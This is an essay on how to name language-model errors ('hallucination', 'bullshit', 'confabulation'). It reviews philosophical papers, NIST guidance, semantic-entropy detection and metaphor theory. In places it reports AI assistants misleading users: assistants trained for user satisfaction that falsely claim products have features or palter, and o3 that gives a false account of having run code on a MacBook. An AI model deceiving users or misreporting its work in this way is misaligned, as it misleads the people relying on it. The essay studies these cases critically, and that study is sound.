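- Soft bullshit comes from a speaker who is indifferent to truth but does not intend to mislead anyone about what they are doing.
- Hard bullshit comes from a speaker who is indifferent to truth and does intend to mislead people about that.

They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and they suggest more tentatively that it may produce hard bullshit too.

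### Does a language model have to be indifferent to truth?

Their argument for soft bullshit doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT has a mind.

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims at convincing text and not at accurate text.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to whether what it produces is true.

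Step 2 is true, but it may not be enough for indifference. A rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They think ChatGPT is different because it produces meaningful text, seems to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers, and its design makes that text convincing.

Fisher thinks this only moves the problem. If ChatGPT has no mental states, it is doubtful that it can be indifferent to anything, and even more doubtful that it is a speaker. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Frankfurt's bullshitter says things without caring whether they are true, so something that doesn't say anything can't be a bullshitter, however much its output resembles speech.

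Step 3 relies on a description of training much like premise 2. The paper describes ChatGPT as a system for predicting the next word, with feedback on whether the prediction was right. In their reply, *Cut the crap* (2025), David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that developers also tune chatbots for correctness. Leaving this out is a serious gap in the argument, and the gap has grown since 2024 as developers have increasingly rewarded answers that a program can check.

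Hicks, Humphries and Slater could respond that a system trained this way only pursues reward. But Frankfurt's contrast depends on whether a speaker pays attention to truth, not whether he values it for its own sake. Frankfurt's liar doesn't value truth, but he isn't a bullshitter, because he keeps track of the facts he wants to hide. Similarly, a student who studies only for marks isn't bullshitting in an exam if she works out each answer. By the same standard, a chatbot isn't indifferent to truth if its answers depend on the information it has about the facts, whatever its training rewarded.

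Some answers seem to depend on such information. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin, although a confident guess would have sounded more convincing. Other answers don't, and Varghese looks like one of them. Accuracy alone can't show which answers depend on this information because, as the paper rightly notes, a human bullshitter can also be right more often than chance.

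ChatGPT's output is hard bullshit only if ChatGPT has something like an intention to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater offer two ways to attribute one to it. The first is that developers shaped ChatGPT by a process resembling artificial selection, which some philosophers think gives animals' mental states their direction. On this view, ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and so to pass for a normal conversational partner. The second is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when that helps to predict what it will do. They think we predict ChatGPT better by supposing that it wants to seem like a person than by supposing that it wants to convey truths.

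The appeal to selection can also support the opposite conclusion. A thermometer has no interest in the temperature, but its function is to show it, so a wrong reading is a failure, not bullshit. If selection gives an artefact its function, a chatbot that developers selected partly for correct answers has the function of giving them. The intentional stance gives mixed results too. Supposing that a chatbot wants to seem like a person would not lead us to expect it to tell users that it is an AI. The supposition works better for o3's story about the MacBook, which presented o3 as someone who had done the work, although copying programmers' phrases would produce the same story.

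### Two answers about John Major and a pond

Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" by a procedure rather than by the speaker's attitude, as Frankfurt does. It means issuing a claim in response to a request for facts without first assessing whether the claim is true or false. A language model can do this without having a mind or being a speaker. The definition also excludes Spock's film review if the user wanted a pastiche, since that isn't a request for facts.

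A model that simply generates the next word is bullshitting by this definition, but Fisher argues that models don't have to work that way. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT produced a story set in the summer of 1992, in which Major emerged soaked and smiling in front of photographers. When she gave it the same prompt in November, it answered that there was no documented incident and that she might be misremembering.

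It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. In a footnote she concedes that it apparently had not, because other users were still getting false accounts. The two replies may have differed only because the program samples at random. But her argument only requires that a check be possible, and she describes several. A program could compare a draft with existing online content before the user sees it, retrieve the answer from a document, or pass the question to other software, such as Wolfram Alpha, which can calculate the distance between two cities from their coordinates.

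The check doesn't have to produce the right answer. Someone who believes an unreliable newspaper and repeats its mistake isn't bullshitting, and Fisher applies the same rule to machines. A chatbot that looked up John Major on an unreliable website and repeated a false story would be wrong but no longer bullshitting.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are much less optimistic about outside sources. A chatbot predicts words both when it writes a query to a database and when it turns the reply into an answer. They think it uses the database to make its text more convincing, not to pass on the information. That seems too strong. If a different distance in the database would have changed the chatbot's answer, then the answer conveys what is in the database, even though the chatbot predicted every word.

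But Fisher's definition is too generous if any check is enough. Suppose a chatbot searches for Varghese, finds nothing and cites it anyway, which is roughly what Schwartz did. It has run a check, but the result made no difference. Fisher avoids this problem in her fuller explanation, where she asks whether information that could confirm or refute a claim constrains what the model produces. This better test makes the refusal to name Batkin's sport a borderline case, because the model consulted no source and assessed no claim, but a signal about the unfamiliar name did constrain its answer.

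### Bullshit without a bullshitter

Because ChatGPT may not be a speaker, one could apply the word "bullshit" to its text instead. The philosopher G. A. Cohen called human writing bullshit when nobody could make it clear, and Frankfurt accepted that such text deserves the name. The Varghese opinion may qualify. But "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "03-07" are clear answers to questions about PGGB and a birthday, and both are wrong. Cohen's definition would exclude most of what people now call hallucination.

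DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, keeps Frankfurt's idea of indifference but attributes it to the training reward. On his account, an assertion is bullshit when its force depends on how it will impress an audience rather than on the evidence for it. He calls this "bullshit without bullshitter". In one of his examples, a chatbot with no access to the current time says it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo, then apologises when the user questions it. DeVilling attributes such answers to training on ratings, because raters tend to prefer confident and complete answers.

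This avoids Fisher's objection, since a reward can be insensitive to truth without anything having an attitude toward truth. But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that none of the signals in such training encode truth, since raters can reward truth when they recognise it. His account fits best when they can't, and most people couldn't tell whether a citation to an obscure appeal was correct.

He adds that good calibration doesn't help a user who can't see it. If a model is right in 35 of the 50 answers it gives with 70% confidence, but words them all as "The answer is X", the user can't tell that 15 of them are wrong. A model could fix this by changing its wording, without learning any new facts.

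### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference instead of inferring it from a model's design. They take many statements and record two things about each. One is p, the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true, which they read from its response to a multiple-choice question. The other is whether the model claims in its ordinary answer that the statement is true. Their Bullshit Index is

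index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. r is the correlation between p, the model's "belief" in this limited sense, and its claims.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the index for different sets of claims.

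| Claims about the four statements | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 1 | 0 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0 | 1 |
| False, false, true, true | −1 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | undefined | undefined |

A model that always says the opposite of what it believes gets the same index as an honest one. This agrees with Frankfurt, for whom a consistent liar isn't indifferent to truth. A worse problem is that the formula gives no score to the salesman in the last row, who says yes to everything and is a textbook bullshitter, because a correlation needs both quantities to vary.

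In the main experiment, two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, acted as shopping assistants. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant had a list of the products' features, sometimes incomplete. Liang and colleagues turned 1,200 shopping scenarios into 3,600 by varying whether the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They compared the models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

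| Assistant's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

On the original scenarios, the index rose from 0.379 to 0.665, which means the correlation between belief and claim fell from about 0.62 to 0.34. The multiple-choice answers suggested that the models had not become much more confused about the products, but were less likely to report the information they had. "Hallucination" describes this badly, since the models' beliefs were largely intact.

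These results support part of the case for "bullshit", since training on ratings can make a model's claims much less dependent on its own information, as DeVilling would expect. But before that training, the claims followed the models' probabilities fairly closely. If the index measures indifference at all, indifference is a matter of degree that training can change, which undermines the claim that every language model is fully indifferent because it predicts words.

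The index doesn't fully capture Frankfurt's notion. In the middle row of the table, the assistant makes a claim with nothing to support it, which is bullshit in his sense. In the bottom row, it has the correct information and contradicts it, which looks more like lying, but both raise the index here. The index also describes a whole set of answers, so it can't be used to determine whether a single answer, such as Varghese, was bullshit. And it equates the model's belief with its multiple-choice response. A model that repeated the myth about the deadly penny in both formats would count as honestly mistaken, even if it had copied both answers from human text.

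A second use of the index is less convincing. Liang and colleagues wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, such as one selling a used car whose engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 on the index and GPT-4o scored 0.987, both close to the maximum. But they calculated these figures only from scenarios in which the assistant had unfavourable information. With so little variation in the truth, even an honest model could show a correlation near zero. The paper's table also contains an error. It gives GPT-4o-mini a correlation of −0.48, which would make the index 0.52, whereas −0.048 would give the reported 0.952.

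The same study covers forms of misleading talk that don't require a false statement. One is paltering, or using true statements to mislead, as when an assistant mentions an investment fund's past returns but leaves out its high risks. After the training on satisfaction, paltering became the form that most harmed shoppers' decisions, and its estimated harm nearly doubled. Most definitions of hallucination don't cover paltering. But a palterer has to choose which truths to leave out, so by Frankfurt's standard he is more like a liar than a bullshitter.

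People also find these forms hard to identify. When Liang and colleagues asked participants to label them, agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such low agreement weakens the case for replacing "hallucination", which has too many definitions, with a term that is supposed to be clearer.

### Would the public be better off with "bullshit"?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater object, like Pearson, that "hallucination" makes false answers sound like exceptions. They also think the word encourages both hype and needless alarm. They propose "bullshit" instead, to warn people not to rely on any answer they haven't checked.

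That warning would have been good advice for Schwartz. But if every answer is bullshit, the word can't be used to distinguish Varghese from a real decision that ChatGPT cites correctly. Karpathy's broad use of "hallucination" has the same drawback. Gunkel and Coghlan object that "bullshit" is as anthropomorphic as "hallucination". The word may also mislead because it often implies bad faith in ordinary speech. DeVilling calls the chatbot a liar in his title, although he argues that it isn't deceiving anyone.

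*Mata v. Avianca* is weak evidence that "hallucination" misleads people. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". If so, his mistake came from not knowing that cases could be invented, rather than from misunderstanding the word. A warning that used either "hallucination" or "bullshit" might have helped him.

The choice of word could also affect which remedies people try. If a chatbot hallucinates its sources, the obvious remedy is to connect it to real ones. Hicks, Humphries and Slater wrote in 2024 that attempts to do this had failed, which was too pessimistic, because the WebGPT experiments had already shown that a browser helped. Nadia Hicks recommends checking AI's legal work against real court records, which can catch many of its mistakes. Searching for the case name isn't enough, though, because the Varghese opinion cited several real decisions that were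 irrelevant to the point at issue, and confirming that they existed would not have revealed this.

Calling the errors "bullshit" directs attention to what training rewards. That is useful too, as OpenAI found when it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. But a developer can change the rewards and add a search tool without deciding what to call the errors.

The last objection Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise to "hallucination" comes from the journalist Benj Edwards, who worries that the term lets companies blame the model for faulty output instead of taking responsibility themselves. But calling ChatGPT a bullshitter also blames the program. They partly avoid this problem by suggesting that the bullshitter may be the user, such as a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is true. Liang and colleagues report that Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who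 wrote the Undark article, instead define a language model's bullshit by the intent of its designers.

Each of these fits some situations. Schwartz may have believed the cases were real when he first cited them in March, and a person who trusts a bad source isn't indifferent to truth. By late April he had looked for Varghese and failed to find it, but he still helped file it again. His conduct had become much more like bullshit, although ChatGPT's text was the same.

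Castel didn't need a theory of what ChatGPT was doing to decide the case. He called the decisions "fake" and "bogus", which describes the documents rather than the program, and judged each lawyer by what that lawyer knew, checked and told the court. OpenAI was not a party, so the order doesn't settle what a company owes to people whom its chatbot misleads. A court could similarly ask whether a developer knew that its chatbot invented citations and vouched for them, what the developer told users, and what it could have done to prevent the problem.

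## Memory gaps and the proposal to say "confabulation", or no mental word at all

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases, it produced a "Varghese" decision that did not exist. Some psychiatrists, journalists and AI researchers think "confabulation" describes this better than "hallucination" or "bullshit". In people, confabulating means filling a gap in memory or explanation with an invented account, without intending to deceive.

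### Confabulation in people

Doctors see confabulation, also called "honest lying", most often in people with severe memory loss, for example from dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. Korsakoff's syndrome results from a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. A man who has spent a month in hospital might tell a doctor who asks about yesterday that he was at the office. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that such stories often fit the person's life and that the person typically believes them.

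People rebuild a remembered event partly from stored details and partly from general knowledge of how such events go. De Boer and colleagues describe a kind of mental "editor" that then checks whether the result fits the person's other memories and the question at hand. In confabulation, this check fails. The man in hospital may be remembering a real day at the office but placing it in the wrong year. So a confabulating patient has both a gap in memory and a faulty check that lets the invented story through.

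Healthy people do something similar when a question misleads them. De Boer and colleagues mention eyewitnesses who falsely remember shattered glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other.

Split-brain patients confabulate about their own actions. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it had no access to the real reason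 for choosing the shovel.

### The case for borrowing the word

In a 2023 Ars Technica article, the journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" for chatbots' mistakes. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) quotes the article at length. Edwards called both "hallucination" and "confabulation" imperfect but preferred the second because there is "a creative gap-filling principle at work". The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also prefers it, arguing that people misremember details all the time. Even Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who argued for "bullshit" in Undark, accept that "confabulation" would be the better of the two psychiatric terms.

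Clinicians mostly object that "hallucination" implies perception. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a language model has no sensory experiences to mistake for real ones. They write that it "is making things up." Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter in the medical journal NEJM AI, likewise argues that "hallucination" wrongly locates the error in perception. He also distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation.

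The clinical account fits the Karpathy error closely, because Claude 3.5 Haiku filled a gap with a plausible title. De Boer and colleagues write that language models have no intrinsic way to monitor their own answers, apart from rudimentary abilities in recent models. But the features for known and unknown names are a crude monitor that failed in this case.

When o3 described the program that had supposedly found its prime number, it was explaining a result whose actual origin it could no longer access, just as the split-brain patient was.

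The comparison with patients who confabulate has limits. Smith and colleagues say that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, but these patients are conscious and usually believe what they say. De Boer and colleagues say that the similarity is in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps and keeping a story coherent, and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. A language model has no memories of its own past to lose. Its "gap" is a fact that was missing from the training text or that training failed to store.

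The argument about imitation also applies to "confabulation". If confabulation requires a monitor that fails, the base model that continued a sentence about Michael Batkin with "Pickleball" was not confabulating, because no part of it was meant to stop the answer. Critics who deny that imitation can be a failure of perception could also deny that it is a failure of memory.

Smith and colleagues extend the comparison to the brain's hemispheres. Confabulation often follows damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves the left hemisphere dominant, literal-minded and too confident. They liken language models to an unsupervised left hemisphere, and a human who checks the output to the right one. The analogy makes their recommendation of human oversight memorable, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it, and the analogy doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

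De Boer and colleagues still think "hallucination" suits speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recordings into text and sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke. Whisper does this more when there is silence or when a speaker articulates poorly, just as hearing loss makes people more likely to hear voices. In one study, about 38% of the inserted passages contained harmful content such as violence or stereotypes, and the voices that patients hear are often abusive too. De Boer and colleagues attribute the programs' harmful content to patterns in the training data, not to anything like a patient's fears. But Whisper, like the captioning programs, has an input that its output can fail to match.

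### Does "hallucination" stigmatise patients?

The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and the researcher Kristoffer Nielbo argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 that "hallucination" is an imprecise and highly stigmatising metaphor. The linguist Annette Gerstenberg reached a similar view, according to the University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025). She sees the word as belonging to an early stage in the terminology of a new field.

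If newspapers constantly use "hallucinating" to mean "producing confident nonsense", readers may come to see people who hallucinate as unreliable about everything. That would be unfair to the many patients who know that their hallucinations are not real.

Concern about stigma doesn't favour "confabulation" over "hallucination", because confabulation is also a symptom. Replacing one word with the other would move any stigma from people who hear voices to people with dementia or brain injuries. Defenders of "confabulation" reply that healthy people confabulate too, but healthy people also hallucinate, for example after a bereavement.

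In a letter quoted by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton recommended "confabulation" as a way to avoid stigmatising both AI and people who hallucinate. But in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) prefer "AI misinformation", which avoids the stigma because it has no clinical meaning.

Østergaard and Nielbo also suggest terms from outside psychiatry for errors of reasoning, such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization", according to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. "Hasty generalization" fits the leap from Karpathy's familiar name to a particular paper fairly well. Neither term fits a birthday picked at random, because it isn't a conclusion from anything. Still, these terms concern how an error arose, unlike "misinformation".

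### The American standards body adopts the word

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose "confabulation" for its voluntary guidance on generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among 12 risks and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. It gives "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing.

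This definition is much broader than the clinical idea, so NIST has in effect renamed nearly everything that people already called hallucination. The definition does not require a memory gap, so it covers a model that repeats a popular myth. De Boer and colleagues exclude that case because they consider a model that learned an error from its training data "simply misinformed". NIST also counts outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, or contradict what the model wrote earlier. The summary that named Sadiq Khan as the winner of Zac Goldsmith's primary would therefore be a confabulation.

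The guidance is also inconsistent about whether these errors are malfunctions. In the main text, NIST calls them "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because the models approximate the statistics of their training data. Critics of "hallucination" say something similar. But in a footnote, NIST suggests one way of sorting the 12 risks that puts confabulation under "risk from malfunction". NIST applies both descriptions to the same category, though each can be right for different errors.

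Another footnote records that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to machines. They could have made the same objection to "confabulation", which doctors use only for people.

### Detecting answers that change

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave "confabulation" a narrower technical meaning in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Their research group's blog post, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), criticizes the use of "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, when there is no reason to expect them all to share one mechanism. They therefore used "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* explains that an answer is arbitrary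 if it changes unpredictably for the same input because of something irrelevant, such as the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices).

Their detector works in three steps. A program asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Another model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. Finally, the program measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. In the simplest version, this measure, called semantic entropy, is

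H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose someone asks for a stranger's birthday ten times. Five answers mean 15 June, though some say "15-06" and others "the fifteenth of June". Three mean 7 March, and two mean 1 January, one of which says "New Year's Day". With natural logarithms, the entropy is

H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

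The table compares this with other ways that ten answers might divide.

| Groups of answers with the same meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

High entropy suggests that the model has no stable answer, and whoever runs the system sets the threshold for a warning. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would flag the stranger's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

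Grouping the answers by meaning is essential. If a model gave Einstein's birthday correctly in ten different wordings, a program that compared only the wordings would count ten different answers and calculate an entropy of 2.30, the same as for ten random dates. Grouping by meaning gives an entropy of zero, because all ten answers state the same date.

The method never checks an answer against the facts, so it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Ten repetitions of the myth about the deadly penny would have an entropy of zero, just as ten repetitions of the correct answer would. Farquhar acknowledged this, telling the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". The method can also wrongly flag correct answers, because ten answers to "Name a song by the Beatles" could all differ and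 all be right.

So the detector is best at finding the errors that Scott Alexander would call guesses, and it misses the imitative falsehoods that models learn from people. This definition of "confabulation" has little to do with the clinical one. It excludes a model that tells the same false story every day, although a patient who did so would still be confabulating.

### Confabulation or semantic illusion?

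Another Oxford paper, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026), gives the word a different technical meaning, although Yarin Gal's group also produced semantic entropy. The paper keeps "hallucination" as the general term but limits it to wrong answers that the model gives without expressing doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues divide these into two kinds by asking the question again in different words.

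- A *semantic illusion* is a wrong answer that the model corrects under at least one equivalent wording or setting. The relevant fact must then be available to it in some form.
- A *confabulation* stays wrong under every wording and setting tried, and the model never expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues suggest that the fact is missing or out of reach.

If the model is always wrong but says at least once that it isn't sure, they count the case as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination.

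The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. One paper treats this question as the standard case of a semantic illusion, but De Boer and colleagues use it as an example of when language models confabulate.

Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions without access to documents. They asked each question in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and levels of randomness, and checked that the new wordings gave no hints. The labels became fairly stable after about ten wordings. They then gave only the original question to 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations.

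The table shows how they classified the wrong answers, using ten wordings.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Some versions also invite "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" moved most of the confabulations into the last column but hardly changed the number of semantic illusions. This fits the view that many invented answers come from pressure to answer rather than from false belief. But a single "I don't know" moves a question to that column, so the models may still have answered most versions of those questions wrongly and without expressing doubt.

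The two kinds of error also differed in how often they were corrected. With the plain instructions, the seven methods that use uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they had detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside facts corrected about 20% of the confabulations. When Kim and colleagues invited the answer "I don't know", few confabulations remained, and the uncertainty methods missed half of them.

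Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since a question counts as a semantic illusion only if a small change can produce the right answer. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears with methods that don't reword anything, such as reading the network's internal activity. That makes the result more informative, but those methods also change how the model answers, so it isn't surprising that they succeed where other small changes do.

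Lucky guesses can also distort the test's results, because one right answer is enough to classify an error as a semantic illusion. A model that picked birthdays at random would be right at least once in ten tries only 2.7% of the time. But if a question had five equally plausible answers, random guessing would produce at least one right answer in ten tries 89% of the time, which would wrongly count as evidence that the model knew the fact. Kim and colleagues warn that the labels are not intrinsic properties of a model, since trying more wordings can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse.

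These papers now use "confabulation" in four ways. The table assumes that the model never expresses doubt.

| Error | De Boer and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several different wrong birthdays, never the right one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same popular myth in every wording | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Two" for Moses, but the right answer when reworded | Yes | Only if the answer varies when repeated | No | Yes |

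All four agree on the stranger's birthday, the clearest case of filling a gap. In other cases, a reader needs a definition of "confabulation" as much as one of "hallucination". Farquhar's detector and Kim's test would work equally well if the papers called the errors "unstable" and "persistent".

### Are invented answers better stories?

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, use the word to describe a tendency in models as well as to avoid suggesting perception. They define confabulation as a "narrative impulse", a tendency to arrange the available information into a consistent story, even when some details have to be invented. People use stories to make sense of events and persuade each other, so Sui and colleagues think that removing this tendency from models might also remove something useful. They suggest creative writing and new legal analogies as possible uses.

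To test the idea, they trained a classifier to recognise stories on Reddit and used it to score conversational replies from three collections. A score near 1 means the classifier rates a reply as very story-like.

| Collection | Hallucinated replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three datasets. But people wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes replies from people and models. Only the hallucinations in HaluEval all came from ChatGPT, and they scored higher by about a tenth of the usual spread between replies. So the evidence that people tell stories when they go beyond their sources is stronger than the evidence that chatbots do.

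Sui and colleagues also report that more story-like replies tend to be more coherent. Across more than 65,000 replies, the relationship is statistically significant but very weak. Their measure of how well the story score accounts for coherence is 0.004, where 0 means not at all.

Even with a strong result, we would not know whether an invented answer was a failure, because that depends on how the answer is used. The Varghese decision would have been fine in a novel, but Schwartz needed a real case to cite in court.

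### Three ways for a metaphor to fail

Pantsar and Fabry think that the search for a better mental word is a mistake. They reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", arguing that each makes chatbot errors harder to understand. Von Csefalvay similarly calls the reliance on "neuropathological metaphors" for AI mistakes unhelpful.

Pantsar and Fabry's argument uses conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. On this theory, a metaphor helps us understand one subject, the target, by matching parts of it with parts of a more familiar one, the source. When people say "I'm a little rusty today", for example, they use what they know about machines to describe a mind. Pantsar and Fabry identify three ways a metaphor can fail.

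1. The source and the target are too different. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out that a snake can kill you.
2. Nobody has found a workable way to match their parts. They give "Mathematics is poetry" as an example.
3. The source is itself unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, because religions describe hell very differently and most people understand life better than hell.

They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that a chatbot has any. Hallucinations happen during perception, but a chatbot produces language, which cognitive scientists treat as a kind of action. And researchers disagree about what hallucinations are and what causes them.

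"Confabulation" avoids the problem about perception, but Pantsar and Fabry find it just as unclear. Some researchers define it by false memory, others by the way people speak or by poor support from evidence. Limiting the word to false memories would make it clearer, but it would then describe someone who seems to remember an event from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Pantsar and Fabry add that people confabulate partly to make sense of events that matter to them, and as far as anyone knows, chatbots don't do this.

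### Does this ask too much of a metaphor?

These standards would also rule out good metaphors. Pantsar and Fabry accept that "I'm a little rusty" tells us something about a mind, even though a mind has no metal to rust and "machine" covers everything from a corkscrew to a computer. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but people still understand what a computer virus does. A metaphor needs only some shared features that its users can identify, so a chatbot's lack of consciousness does not rule out a mental metaphor.

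Their objection about matching parts is stronger, but only for systems that lack an input, such as a photograph, that we could match with the stimulus. For a chatbot asked about a birthday, "confabulation" fits better than "hallucination" because we can match the missing fact with the gap in memory and the likely-sounding date with the invented story. This comparison is informative even if nothing in the chatbot corresponds to childhood memories.

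Pantsar and Fabry anticipate the reply that this is only a matter of words. They point out that people who defend one of these metaphors usually attack the others, so those people can't consistently say the choice doesn't matter. They also worry that some users will take the words literally. Nearly everyone understands that a thermostat has no real desires, but a chatbot that apologises for its mistakes is easier to misread. OpenAI acknowledged a similar risk in a footnote to its report on GPT-4 but kept using "hallucination". Pantsar and Fabry suspect that using the word helps companies hide a weakness in their products.

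Another possible reply is that the metaphors rely on everyday ideas of hallucination and confabulation, which need not be as precise as scientific ones. Pantsar and Fabry answer that everyday ideas vary at least as much between people and cultures, and that scientists should use the more precise concepts when they have them. This is a fair demand on a research paper, but it matters less in a warning to users, who only need to know that an answer may be invented.

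They end by asking what we would lose if we called chatbot errors "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". If we used only those words, we would lose some useful distinctions. A popular myth, an invented birthday and a miscounted letter are all wrong, but they have different causes and need different remedies. "Wrong" also doesn't cover a summary that adds a true fact missing from the article. But we can make these distinctions in plain language too. "The model gave a different date each time" is longer than "the model confabulated" but more informative, because it describes what happened and doesn't depend on how the reader defines "confabulated".

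Pantsar and Fabry are right that nobody needs a mental metaphor to understand these errors, but they haven't shown that such metaphors never help. The parallel between o3 and the split-brain patient, for example, suggests checking whether a system still has access to the reasons for its answer before asking it to explain them. Pantsar and Fabry may also object less to "confabulation" now, since they name only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" in the abstract of the version in the journal *Synthese*.

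### Does "fabrication" imply intent?

Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which 40.46% preferred another word, "fabrication".

Applied to information, "fabricate" usually suggests deliberate invention, though it can also simply mean to make, as when a factory fabricates steel parts. Universities treat fabricating data as misconduct, and a scientist who misremembers a result has not fabricated it. Sui and colleagues prefer "confabulation" partly because they think it better conveys the absence of malicious intent.

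"Fabricate" suggests intent more strongly in some sentences than in others. "ChatGPT fabricated a case" describes something ChatGPT did and prompts readers to ask why. "The filing cited a fabricated case" describes the case, much as Castel's "fake" and "bogus" did, and readers learn the most important thing about it, that no court ever decided it.

"Confabulation" is also narrower than "hallucination". It suits the Varghese decision, the reviews of films that don't exist and o3's MacBook, but not the myth about the penny, because people made that up long before any language model repeated it.
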